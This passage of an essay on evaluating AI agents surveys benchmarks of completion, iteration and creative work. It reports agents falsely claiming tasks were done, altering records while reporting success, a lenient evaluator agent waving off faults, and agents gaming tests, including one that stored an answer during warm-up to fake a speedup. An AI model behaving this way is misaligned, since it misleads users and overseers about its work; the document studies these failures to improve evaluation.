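In office work, the evidence for a completion claim is often a database record. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an agent that has to add a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking. The agent looks up the reservation and tells the customer that it has added the request, but the field in the booking is still empty. ThinkingBox passes the run only if the request is in the booking and the support ticket is closed with the right resolution. The agent may use its tools in any order. A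 judge model checks only whether the agent said that the room was subject to availability.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on 507 tasks of this kind, from refunds to insurance claims. The checks also fail a run that makes an extra change, such as altering another customer's record. Each model tried each task 20 times, starting from the same records:

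| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The first two models are practically tied on a single attempt, but Claude Opus 5 is much more consistent. GPT-5.4 solved 128 tasks on every attempt and never solved 45. Its results on the other 334 varied between attempts, so one checked success is weak evidence that the next customer will get the same service.

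On average, about 80% of failed runs involved a tool error or unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10% of failures, the agent changed the records incorrectly, sometimes while reporting success. Each failure is counted in only one category, so these figures don't measure how often agents made false claims. An agent that admits it couldn't change a booking normally scores zero, the same as one that falsely claims it did.

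Among the 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs in Advani's study, 36% ended with a false claim of success, 44% with an honest admission or a handover, and 20% were unclear. False claims made up 47% of the failures in retail but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also act and check the result. *RUIBench* (2026), which tests coding agents that control robots, found that 82% of Claude Code's failed runs and 71% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion, usually without the agent checking the scene again. *CodeActionBench* (2026), also a robot benchmark, found false success claims in 15% to 34% of failed attempts, depending on the agent. It counts runs with no claim separately, because an agent that runs out of time may never have said whether it succeeded. The rates vary so much that one setting's result is a poor guide to another's.

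### Three kinds of completion claim

A *false claim* contradicts the evidence. An *unverified claim that happens to be true* is correct, but the agent had not done enough to know that. An *honest report of partial work* states what the agent finished and what it didn't.

People can disagree about how much checking the middle kind needs. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent said that installing some packages had created a certain file. The file had not existed before, and the installation had succeeded, but the agent never checked that the file was there. The detector flagged the claim, while the human annotators accepted it because the installer normally creates that file. A sensible rubric would require more checking when a check is easy or a mistake would be serious. If an unverified claim turns out to be true, the agent should keep its outcome credit and lose a little process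 credit for not checking.

Run B's claim that it built and rendered all six scenes is false, and a grader doesn't need to decide whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. If the report had also said that the final version had no visual faults, that claim would have been true but unverified, because the agent exported the second version without looking at it. An honest report would have said that the agent rendered four scenes and filled the last 20 seconds with stock footage.

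It is easiest to decide whether that honest report should outscore the false one when both accompany the same video. Yang and colleagues propose giving both runs the same credit for the task and scoring the reports separately. The honest run then scores higher overall, as it should, because the user knows which scenes are missing and can ask for them. When users caught a false or unsupported claim, they sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort it out. The study doesn't show what happened when nobody noticed.

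An agent could also protect its reporting score by saying very little. "The trailer may be incomplete" is true of run B, but it omits the four finished scenes. Yang and colleagues therefore want evaluations to include overcautious reports as well, so that an agent can't earn full marks by leaving things out.

The comparison is harder when the honest agent delivers less. If an agent gives up after ten minutes and says so, the user has no trailer, whereas run B's user has four usable scenes and a false description of them. Ranking every honest failure above every false success would reward giving up early. But if both runs end with nothing usable, the honest one should rank higher. Multiplying the outcome by an honesty gate would give both runs zero, so the evaluator has to publish the reporting score separately or give false success a negative score.

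## Does more iteration improve the work, and how is it graded?

Both agents in the trailer example could truthfully report that they had revised their work. Iteration means making a version, inspecting it, judging what is wrong and revising it. The agent in run A did all of this, but the agent in run B revised its work without inspecting it or judging what was wrong.

A rubric that gives points for a second version would score the two runs the same, and an agent could earn more points by exporting the film five times. An evaluator can count revisions from the trajectory alone, but needs the intermediate versions and a grade for each to find out whether the revisions helped.

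### Drawing past the best version

TryAI's *"Drawing" the Mona Lisa with GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, and Grok* (2026) describes an experiment that tracked quality during the run. TryAI, a startup that sells access to language models, gave four models a blank canvas and a few colored-pencil tools. The models could set the color, tip width and pressure, and could draw, smudge, erase, and view the canvas to decide what to fix. Each model copied two paintings, the Mona Lisa and Van Gogh's Starry Night, and drew five pictures from written prompts. Only the eight copies received a similarity score, because the other pictures had no original to compare with.

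All eight ended below their best intermediate version, according to IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026). Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its Mona Lisa 22 times, and the copy peaked at about the fifth review. A machine-written summary of the experiment, *Four AI Models Attempt to Draw the Mona Lisa and Other Artworks* (2026), gives the copy's score as 0.449 at the peak and 0.337 at the end, a drop of a quarter. Claude Fable 5 reviewed its own Mona Lisa 27 times, but the score hardly changed after the fifth review.

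The most active models did not make the best drawings either. TryAI preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's seven drawings, which cost $7.74, to Claude Fable 5's, which cost $160.58. It called Grok 4.5's final pieces "basically garbage", although the model made 1,349 tool calls, 65% of them to adjust settings.

The result for all eight copies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last version in a long series is rarely the best even when quality isn't falling. If a model makes ten equally good versions and their scores vary at random, the last will score highest one time in ten. There is then a 43% chance that none of eight such runs ends on its best version. Gemini's large drop is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single run. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected that TryAI hadn't repeated the runs. They also pointed out that the models had no undo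 tool. A model that can erase its work but not restore it may be unable to return to an earlier version, even if it rates that version the best.

The score has limits of its own. In its standard form, structural similarity compares a small patch $x$ of the drawing with the same patch $y$ of the original:

$$\text{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)},$$

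where $\mu$ is the average brightness of a patch, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The score for the whole picture is the average over all patches. An evenly shaded patch has no variance, so it scores close to zero where the original has detail. If the model then draws an eye slightly too low, the covariance can become negative, and the patch scores less than it did without the eye. A viewer might still prefer the face with eyes. Some of the measured decline could therefore come from models adding detail in slightly wrong places. TryAI itself says that its drawing contests are "not objective tests of model capability".

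### Handing the judgment to a second agent

TryAI's models had to judge their own drawings. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, reports that agents are bad at this. They confidently praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre, especially in design. For a project at Anthropic, he therefore split the job between two agents:

1. The generator builds a web page from a short request.
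2. The evaluator opens the live page in a browser, tries it out, takes screenshots, scores it and writes a critique.
3. The generator reads the critique and either refines the page or starts again in a different style.

The agents repeated this for 5 to 15 rounds, which took up to four hours. Both received the same four criteria:

- Design quality: do the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood?
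- Originality: did the designer make deliberate choices, or is this a template with stock components?
- Craft: are the spacing, contrast and hierarchy of the type sound?
- Functionality: can users find the main actions and complete their tasks without guessing?

Rajasekaran gave more weight to the first two, because Claude already did well on craft and functionality but tended to produce bland pages. He also gave the evaluator sample designs with detailed scores, so that its judgments matched his and drifted less between rounds. Asking whether a page follows a set of design principles gets more consistent answers than asking whether it is beautiful. The principles still reflect one person's taste, and someone else could reject a page that meets all of them.

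The evaluator's scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off. In one run, the generator had made a polished but conventional site for a Dutch art museum by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded it and built a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls and doorways between the galleries. Rajasekaran had not seen anything like it come from a single attempt.

Some of the improvement came from the criteria rather than from iteration, because even the first version, made before the evaluator had given any feedback, was better than a page made without them. The wording of the criteria also influenced the style, and a phrase about "museum quality" made the designs more alike. The rising scores are hard to interpret because they came from the same evaluator whose critiques the generator was following. The generator may partly have adapted to what that evaluator scored highly. Rajasekaran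 regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A better test would ask people who had not written the criteria to compare the first, middle and last versions without knowing their order.

He later applied the method to whole applications. A third agent, the planner, expanded a one-sentence request into a specification. Before each stage of work, the generator and the evaluator agreed on what would count as done, and one stage had 27 criteria. The criteria acted as a gate. Work that fell below the minimum on any of them failed, but the generator received a list of faults and could try again.

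He compared this arrangement with a single agent by having each build a program that lets users design simple video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the games didn't respond to the controls. The three agents built a program that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. We can't tell from this comparison how much the repeated reviews contributed, because he ran each setup only once and only the three-agent setup had a planner.

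The evaluator was also too lenient at first: it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, he stopped dividing the work into stages and had the evaluator review the application only after the generator had finished a full build. He concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the generator can't do the task reliably alone. An extra round of review that helps one model may therefore waste money with the next.

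### Similar scores, different weaknesses

Programs that a test can score give better evidence about iteration than drawings or web pages do. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 research and engineering tasks, such as training a small model or speeding up a sorting program. Each task starts from a working but deliberately poor solution, which the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve. A program scores the result from 0 to 1 relative to the starting point and an expert's solution. Each model attempted every task three times, for 756 runs in total.

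The agents had to save a version after each iteration, so the researchers could track the score during the run. They calculated three process scores without a judge model.

**Solution framing** measures how soon the agent reaches a good solution. If $x_i$ is the score of version $i$, let $h_i$ be the highest score up to that point. The framing score is

$$C_1 = \frac{1}{3}\left(\bar{h}_{1\text{–}5} + \bar{h}_{6\text{–}10} + \bar{h}_{11\text{–}20}\right),$$

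where each term is the average of $h_i$ over those versions. If the agent stops early, its best score carries forward to version 20.

**Execution** is the average credit for delivering working versions. A version gets 0 if it doesn't run, or if it gives wrong results on a task that tests for them. A working version gets 1 if the agent had no failed builds while making it, 0.85 if it had one, and at least 0.5 however many it had.

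**Feedback control** measures how the agent deals with setbacks. It is the average of retention and recovery. Retention is the final score divided by the best score in the run. Recovery is the share of a drop in score that the agent regains, divided by the number of versions it needed, with a further deduction for extra trials between saved versions. If the score never drops, feedback control equals retention.

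GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar average final scores (0.663 and 0.652) and the same framing score (0.555). But GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution (0.958 against 0.889), while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on feedback control (0.920 against 0.858). This suggests that a developer should work on different weaknesses in the two models.

The detailed figures make the second difference look less like a strength of Gemini's:

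| Model | Versions scored per run | First version's share of the best score | Share of the best score kept | Recovery | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.6 | 53% | 98% | 0.71 | 0.739 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.0 | 46% | 96% | 0.70 | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.1 | 45% | 96% | 0.61 | 0.663 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 84% | 99% | 0.32 | 0.652 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 5.2 | 53% | 93% | 0.53 | 0.587 |
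| LongCat-2.0 | 5.4 | 58% | 96% | 0.52 | 0.572 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.9 | 64% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.502 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made a strong first attempt and stopped after two or three versions, so it had few chances to make its work worse. When its score did drop, it recovered less than GPT-5.5. LongCat-2.0 had the highest feedback control score, 0.928, largely because it also had few chances to make its work worse. Meituan, which makes LongCat-2.0, employs most of the researchers, but they warn that a short run can get a high score without showing any ability to recover.

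The number of versions a model makes is a poor predictor of its result. GLM-5.2 made the most versions but came second, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 with a quarter as many. But these comparisons don't show how much an extra round helps a particular model, because the models also differ in skill.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues stopped runs near the midpoint and continued each one in two ways. One agent kept its memory and notes from the earlier rounds, while the other started afresh with only the current solution. Across 32 tasks, six of the seven models produced a better next version on average with the memory, by between 0.04 and 0.15, and Kimi K2.7 Code did slightly worse. The agents had usually learned something from the earlier rounds, such as which approaches didn't work, but what they learned could also be wrong. One DeepSeek agent tried a stronger algorithm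 once, found it slow and gave up on it, while the agent without that memory tried it again and made it work.

Most of these agents kept far more of their best score than Gemini did in TryAI's drawing test. They had saved versions to return to, and they could measure whether a program had become faster or more accurate. When the researchers had another model improve LongCat-2.0's harness, it added a rule to restore the best version before finishing. The new harness raised the average score by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop it and by 0.06 on similar ones, but brought no clear gain on other kinds of task. The gains can't be credited to restoring the best version alone, because the harness also had other new rules, such as trying a bigger change when progress stalls.

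### Measures from saved versions

An evaluator can measure the effect of iteration in any task by saving each version and grading it by the same standard. Suppose five versions of a trailer score 0.50, 0.65, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.60, and the agent delivers the last one.

The **change per revision** is the difference between each score and the one before it, here +0.15, +0.07, −0.06 and −0.06. The average change, +0.025, depends only on the first and last scores, so it doesn't show that the first two revisions raised the score and the last two lowered it. The evaluator should report each change separately.

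The **loss against the best version** is the highest score minus the score of the delivered version, or 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. The agent delivered a better trailer than its first attempt, but lost more than half of the 0.22 it had gained. If it had delivered the third version, the loss would have been zero, even with the two failed revisions that followed.

That result seems right. An agent can't know that a version is its best until it has tried to improve it, and deducting points for every drop would discourage experiments like the museum's tenth round. The mistake is delivering the worse version when a better one is available. If the harness offers no way to save or restore work, the harness is partly at fault.

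The loss shouldn't be the only measure, because an agent that stops after its first version always has a loss of zero. The feedback control score has the same weakness. The five-version run would get 0.42, the average of 0.83 for retention and zero for recovery, while an agent that delivered only the first version would get a perfect 1 for a worse trailer. That agent's framing score would be lower, at 0.50 against 0.70, so the feedback control and framing scores need to appear together.

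Counting **defects** helps explain why a score rose or fell. The evaluator applies the same list of checks to every version. If the first cut has a flickering shadow and a misspelled title, and the second has the same misspelling and a gap in the sound, the revision fixed one defect and introduced another, so the total is still two. The evaluator needs the trajectory to tell whether the agent found the flicker and fixed it or removed it by accident when it rebuilt the scene. A deliberate fix deserves more process credit.

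Comparing the evaluator's reports from different rounds is not enough to show whether the work improved. In another of Rajasekaran's projects, a music program, the first report listed missing instrument panels, missing graphical effect editors, and clips that users couldn't drag along the timeline. The second no longer listed the dragging problem or the missing panels, so the generator had probably fixed those. It still listed the missing effect editors, and it added that the record button didn't record and that users couldn't split clips. The generator may have introduced the two new faults, or the evaluator may have missed them the first time. Running the second round's checks on the first version would show which.

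A rising score can also come from cheating. Li and colleagues examined the best solution from each model on each task and found that 16 of the 252 exploited a weakness in the test. In a separate trial, a Gemini agent asked to speed up a standard calculation stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run. Its score rose sharply, but the calculation was no faster. Evaluators should check large gains for shortcuts before crediting them to iteration.

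Errors in grading make the loss look larger than it is, because the version with the highest score is likely to be one the judge overrated. If five versions are equally good and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the measured loss will average about 0.06. To avoid this, the evaluator can grade each version several times in random order, then use some of the grades to choose the best version and the rest to measure the loss. For programs, Li and colleagues ignore changes of less than 0.01, but two people's grades for the same web task differed on average by more than the whole loss in the trailer example.

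More grading reduces random error, but it can't resolve a difference in taste. When Rajasekaran preferred a middle version that the evaluator had scored below the last one, choosing the last version meant no loss of quality by the evaluator's scores but some loss by his own judgment.

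## How is creative output graded when no single answer is right?

People who commission trailers face the same kind of difference in taste that Rajasekaran had with his evaluator agent. Many trailers could satisfy a request for 60 seconds and six scenes, and two experienced editors can reasonably prefer different ones. The best trailer may also be good in a way that nobody anticipated when writing the rubric. The outcome score is therefore uncertain even if the grader has unlimited time to watch the finished video.

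### Where professionals agree

Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, tried to separate shared professional standards from differences in taste. They recruited 28 professionals from Contra, a network of independent creatives, to judge ad images, brand images, product videos, landing pages and desktop apps. Four AI models each produced one output for every brief. A professional compared the four in pairs without knowing which model had made which, then rated each from 1 to 5 on three scales:

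- Prompt adherence: does it follow the brief?
- Usability: could a professional use it for this campaign or product?
- Visual appeal: is it interesting, cohesive and polished?

The briefs followed three stages of a creative job. In ideation, the professional wants a promising direction. In mockup, they want a worked-out version of it, and in refinement, they want a few precise corrections to a nearly finished piece.

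Hopkins and colleagues count about 15,000 judgments, made up of 5,940 comparisons, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments. They may have counted each comparison twice, once for each of the two models in it. Their published win rates imply 495 occasions on which one person judged one brief. At six comparisons per occasion, that makes 2,970 comparisons, half the number they report.

The professionals mostly agreed about unreadable text, broken layouts and outputs that ignored the brief. When all the outputs were competent, the reviewers' comments turned to personal preference. Scores for one ad image's visual appeal ranged from 1 to 4. One reviewer compared it to luxury fashion photography, and another thought it looked cheap. Hopkins and colleagues infer a rough order of priorities from the comments: an output must first be usable, usable outputs are then ranked by how well they follow the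 prompt, and visual appeal decides close contests.

They measured agreement on the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the outputs identically and 0 when the rankings have nothing in common:

| Domain | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

For ad images, agreement rose between ideation and refinement as attention moved to details that people can check, such as typography, which accounted for 3% of the comments in ideation and about 34% in refinement. For landing pages, agreement fell. One model was clearly ahead in ideation, but by refinement all four were producing acceptable pages and the professionals chose by preference. So agreement depends on the set of options as well as on the criterion, and an evaluator could raise it by including some bad work.

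Agreement was much lower on which of a single model's outputs were better. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was below 0.2 in 37 of 60 cases and above 0.5 in only four. Some of this disagreement must be taste, but people would also have little to agree on if a model's pages were all about equally good. Hopkins and colleagues describe disagreement among professionals as a difference in taste, not measurement error. Their experiment can't fully establish that, because each person made each comparison only once, so a careless answer can't be distinguished from an unusual preference.

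Results also varied by stage of the work. In product videos, Google's Veo 3.1 won 61% of its comparisons in ideation but 39% in refinement, where it tended to add new elements when the brief asked for a small edit. Hopkins and colleagues report that no model led all three stages in any domain. However, the four models' ratings did not differ significantly in six of the ten mockup and refinement contests, so some of these changes in the lead may be due to chance.

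Which model leads also depends on whether one counts first places or comparisons won. In brand images, Gemini 3 Image took the most first places at every stage. Yet in ideation it won only 49% of its comparisons, against 63% for GPT Image 1.5, so when it didn't come first it must usually have come near the bottom. It more likely suited some briefs and failed on others than divided people by taste, because the professionals agreed unusually well about which of its images were good (alpha was 0.59).

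The study covers only single outputs from models, so it has no trajectories to grade. Its findings may still explain why the two trailers are hard to rank. Someone still choosing a direction could prefer run B's striking storyboard, then a week before release prefer the run that repaired its flickering shadow.

### Meeting the request and doing it well

Another approach is to decide in advance which questions have a yes-or-no answer. *VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (Ouyang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 211 tasks in which agents make presentations, static graphics, animations and videos, or web interfaces. Each task specifies an audience, a purpose and a medium. In one, the agent makes five cards explaining hurricane forecasts to the general public on a phone.

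The first half of the grade, Task Fulfillment, covers compliance (required facts, file formats, parts that the agent must leave unchanged) and, for web interfaces, function. A judge model answers each check with yes or no. The checks form $m$ groups, and a group passes only if every check in it passes. If $g$ groups pass, the base score is

$$B = 50 \times \frac{g}{m}.$$

The second half, Artifact Performance, has 18 criteria under four headings: content, organization, visuals and delivery. Delivery means that the user can open the work, edit it and trace its sources. The judge rates each criterion from −3 to +3. A 0 means complete and free of real defects, but ordinary. A +1 is worth 10 points, a +2 is worth 25 and a +3 is worth 50. If $C$, $O$, $V$ and $D$ are the weighted averages of these points under the four headings, the total is

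$$S = B + 0.25\,C + 0.15\,O + 0.50\,V + 0.10\,D.$$

Ordinary work that meets every requirement therefore gets 50.

To earn a +3, a design must solve a real problem in the task in a non-obvious way, and clearly better than a polished conventional design would. This lets the judge reward ideas that the rubric's writer did not foresee. Such ideas seem rare so far. No output that met every requirement gained more than 25 of the 50 available performance points.

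| Model | Fulfillment (out of 50) | Performance (−50 to 50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.5 | 21.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.4 | 20.0 | 69.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.4 | 16.6 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.0 | 0.2 | 42.1 |

The best models meet nearly every requirement, and performance accounts for 73% of the gap between the top and bottom totals. But the judge was GPT-6 Astra, which also ranked first, and Ouyang and colleagues leave validation by people and independent judges to future work. If a judge favours its own style, that bias can distort a layout rating far more than a check for a missing file. The performance scores, which produce most of the gap, are therefore less trustworthy than the requirement scores.

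The performance grade also covers faults that aren't matters of taste. In one task, an agent had to animate three standing waves, each with a marker moving along with it. Kimi K3's animation passed every fulfillment check, but its three markers all completed four cycles while the waves completed four, eight and twelve. This is a physics error, but no requirement covered it, so it lowered the performance score instead. Poor typography was the most common fault, appearing in about half of the assessments, and it included problems that are hardly a matter of preference, such as text only 5 to 8 pixels high on a phone.

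Adding the two halves can make the ranking of two trailers depend on how the evaluator groups the requirements. Suppose run A meets every requirement but gets 0 on every criterion because it is dull, for a total of 50. Run B breaks two requirements, on the six scenes and the accurate report, but gets +2 on every criterion for organization and visuals and 0 on the rest, which adds 16.25 points. If the requirements form five groups, run B gets 30 + 16.25 = 46.25 and loses. If the same requirements form ten groups and run B still fails two, it gets 40 + 16.25 = 56.25 and wins. The evaluator needs a gate for any requirement that high scores on the criteria should not offset.

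### Editing video

Film editing tests whether agents can do creative work with material that they must first watch and understand. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticVBench*, worked with 20 people from film studios, video AI companies and social media to write 100 tasks of four kinds:

| Task | Number | What the agent does | How it is graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 18 | Chooses the clip that matches each slot in a storyboard | Program counts the correct clips |
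| Repair | 18 | Finds and fixes a fault in a video | Program compares the result with a clean version or a list of correct cuts |
| Sequencing | 28 | Puts shuffled clips in order | Program compares the order with the original |
| Repurpose | 36 | Turns a film, talk, match or concert into a short video that follows a brief | Program checks the format; people answer yes-or-no questions about visuals, story and sound |

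Only Repurpose is open-ended. An editor might find a better order for the shuffled clips than the original, but it would lose points.

The scores for Assembly are corrected for guessing. If $r$ is the share of slots with the right clip and each slot has $k$ candidates, the score is

$$\frac{r - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

With three candidates per slot, the best agent's average score of 0.38 corresponds to choosing the right clip in about 59% of slots, and the human score of 0.81 corresponds to about 87%. On Repurpose, the best agent scored 0.30 and the human editors scored 0.95. The best combination of model and harness reached only 31% overall. GPT-5.5 led in all four kinds of task, ahead of models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors.

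The human scores, which Cao and colleagues call expert performance, come from students and trainees in university film programmes. Three of them completed each task in a sample of the benchmark, using ordinary editing software, and the median of their scores counted. The agents had 30 minutes per task, although the tasks take people between half an hour and a week. In 83% of the Repurpose failures that Cao and colleagues classified, the agent lost track of the long source material, typically using up its allowance on transcripts and still frames before assembling anything. The harness also affected the results. GPT-5.5 scored 0.38 on Assembly in one harness and 0.18 in another. Part of the gap between the human and agent scores therefore reflects the time limit and the harness.

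The yes-or-no questions were meant to keep personal taste out of the grading. The experts had to turn criteria such as "good pacing" into things a grader could observe, and they rewrote or removed any question that depended on preferring one plausible edit over another. They also revised or dropped questions on which graders often disagreed, which partly explains the final agreement rates of 96% to 98%. These rates show that people can grade the questions consistently, but a video could meet nearly all the criteria and still bore its audience.

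The highest-scoring Repurpose run shows what such a rubric can miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to make a 60-second recap of *KNEAD*, a short comedy about a 1950s housewife and alien possession. It wrote the narration from the brief, cut four clips at fixed times and generated a background chord from three tones. It extracted still frames from the film but never opened them, so it made the recap without seeing the film. The run took eight minutes and cost about 20 cents. It received a higher outcome grade than every run in which an agent had studied the footage, but almost any process rubric would have penalised it.

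### Building games

*From Code to Playable Systems* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a game works by playing it. Its benchmark, CEGame-Bench, has 50 tasks on five engines, the software studios use to build games. An agent has an hour to build each game, starting with an empty project, a set of licensed art and sound, and a design document that fixes the levels and rules.

The evaluation program sends key presses and other real input to the finished game. It reads the game's state through a small interface that the agent must provide, and checks those readings against the screen or the logs. If a dash uses one charge according to the document, the program dashes and checks whether the player has one fewer charge. It also tries to play the game to the end, and closes and reopens it to test saving. A judge model grades only the presentation.

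| Dimension | What it covers | Points | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | The project compiles and loads | 10 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Completeness | The specified content is there | 30 | 21.3 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Mechanics | The rules work during play | 20 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Lifecycle | Transitions, restarts and saves work | 20 | 13.1 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
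| Feedback | The player can see what happened | 10 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Presentation | The game looks right | 10 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | | 100 | 71.4 | 45.3 | 41.5 |

Nearly every project compiled, but the program could reach the ending in only 16% of the 1,050 runs, and 4% of the games met every critical requirement. Engineers who directed coding agents for 6 to 14 hours per game averaged 96.4 points, so the specifications were achievable. The agents working alone rarely ran out of time, since about nine in ten runs finished before the hour was up. These agents spent at most 13% of their steps playing or looking at the game. When Dong and colleagues gave three of the models instructions and helper programs for playtesting and repair, scores excluding presentation rose by 14 to 24 points on 15 difficult games.

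Dong and colleagues say they don't measure whether a game is enjoyable. The writer of the design document has already made most of the creative decisions, and an agent that faithfully builds a tedious game can get full marks. This is a sensible test of production, because nobody can enjoy a game that breaks on the second level, but it doesn't measure whether an agent could design a good game.

### The objection to separate criteria

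All three benchmarks divide the work into parts and grade each one. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, argue that this can't capture creative quality because the parts depend on each other. In a story, a character's psychology shapes the plot, the plot limits the tone, and the tone affects the theme.

A small invented example makes the argument concrete. A director rates four versions of a horror trailer out of 10:

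| | Loud music | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Fast cuts | 7 | 3 |
| One long shot | 4 | 9 |

Suppose a rubric gives a fixed number of points for each style of cutting and each choice of sound, then adds them. The totals for fast cuts with music and a long shot with silence must then have the same sum as the totals for fast cuts with silence and a long shot with music, because both sums contain the same four numbers. The director's ratings add up to 16 for the first pair and 7 for the second. No choice of points can reproduce these ratings, because silence is good with the long shot and bad with fast cuts.

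Zou and Xu put this in terms of probability. Let $x$ be a creative choice and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the demands on it. They argue that scoring each demand separately amounts to replacing

$$P(x \mid y_1, \dots, y_n) \quad \text{with} \quad \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x \mid y_i),$$

which loses whatever the demands do in combination. They also object that a rubric written in advance can't credit a quality that nobody anticipated.

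Zou and Xu had tried separate criteria themselves. Their annotation scheme had six main dimensions, each with two or three subdivisions and some with a third level. Annotators could tell that a paragraph didn't work as a whole but could not assign the fault to any one item, and when forced to, they distorted their judgment. Zou and Xu give no figures for this failure and didn't compare rubric grades with overall judgments. Their experiment instead tests whether about 100 examples of experts' reasoning make a small model more sensitive to literary quality. The effect was barely significant on 20 pairs of passages (p = 0.041), at the best of seven points in training.

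The argument shows that adding up fixed points for fixed features can fail, but not how much is lost in practice. It is weaker when the grader rates each criterion after watching the whole trailer, because such a grader can give silence a high mark for sound if it suits the long shot. It applies much more strongly to a checklist that only records whether the trailer has music. Rubrics can also make one part depend on another. In CEGame-Bench, presentation can earn at most half its points if the evaluation program can't finish the game. Either kind of rubric can still miss qualities nobody foresaw, unless it includes something like the +3 rating for a non-obvious solution.

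### Comparing whole works

The simplest reply to Zou and Xu is to show people two complete works and ask which they prefer. Nobody has to list the good qualities in advance, and silence and a long shot can count together. The usual way to turn these choices into scores, which Hopkins and colleagues also used, is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each work or model a strength $s$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

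A model with three times the strength of another should win 75% of their comparisons.

Preferences don't explain why a work won, so a developer learns little about what to fix. Small samples are also noisy. In the ideation stage for product videos, Veo 3.1 beat Kling 3.0 in 23 of 36 comparisons (64%). If both were equally good, a result at least that lopsided in either direction would occur about 13% of the time. A preference between the two finished trailers also doesn't account for run B's stock clip.

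The Bradley–Terry model also places every work on a single scale, so a divided audience and an indifferent one can produce the same scores. If half the viewers always choose trailer A and the other half always choose trailer B, each trailer wins 50% of the time, just as it would if every viewer flipped a coin.

A panel makes the difference visible, provided that the evaluator keeps the individual votes. Suppose six viewers rate two trailers out of 10:

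| | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Trailer B | 9, 9, 8, 2, 1, 1 | 5 |

A company that must show one trailer to everybody might choose A, while a director looking for a devoted audience might choose B, and the average rating doesn't help either of them decide. The evaluator should publish the individual ratings and describe the viewers, because high ratings from three horror fans are a good sign only if the film is meant for horror fans.

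Hopkins and colleagues similarly advise developers that a model should reliably meet the standards professionals share, and follow the particular user's direction where professionals differ. Training it towards the average preference would make its work more uniform. For an agent making a trailer, a flickering shadow should always count as a fault, but a slow pace should count only if the user wanted a fast one.

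Some disagreement is just noise, since graders may have been tired or read an ambiguous brief differently. An evaluator can check for this by showing them some of the same pairs a week later, with the order changed. If graders who disagreed make the same choices again, they probably have different tastes. If many change their minds, the evaluator needs more judgments or a clearer brief before attributing the split to the trailers.

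## How far do process and output diverge in open-ended work?

When viewers disagree about a trailer, its outcome score is uncertain, and so is the gap between that score and the score for how the agent worked. The gap also depends on how the evaluator measures it.

### Measuring the gap

Subtracting the outcome score from the process score usually means little, because a point on one scale is not necessarily equivalent to a point on the other. In the trailer example, run A scored 0.95 on process, for things like testing the renderer, and 0.40 on outcome, which reflected how much viewers enjoyed the film. The difference was 0.55, but it would have been 0.30 if the evaluator had used a harder process rubric and given run A 0.70 for the same work.

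A correlation avoids this problem because it stays the same when the evaluator shifts or stretches either scale. It measures whether runs with higher process scores tend to have higher outcome scores. In ClawTrack, the correlation was 0.466.

An evaluator can also compare every pair of agents that attempted the same task, and count how often the one with the better process delivered the worse result. If $C$ of $N$ pairs have the same order on both scores and $D$ have the opposite order, then

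$$\text{Kendall's tau} = \frac{C - D}{N}.$$

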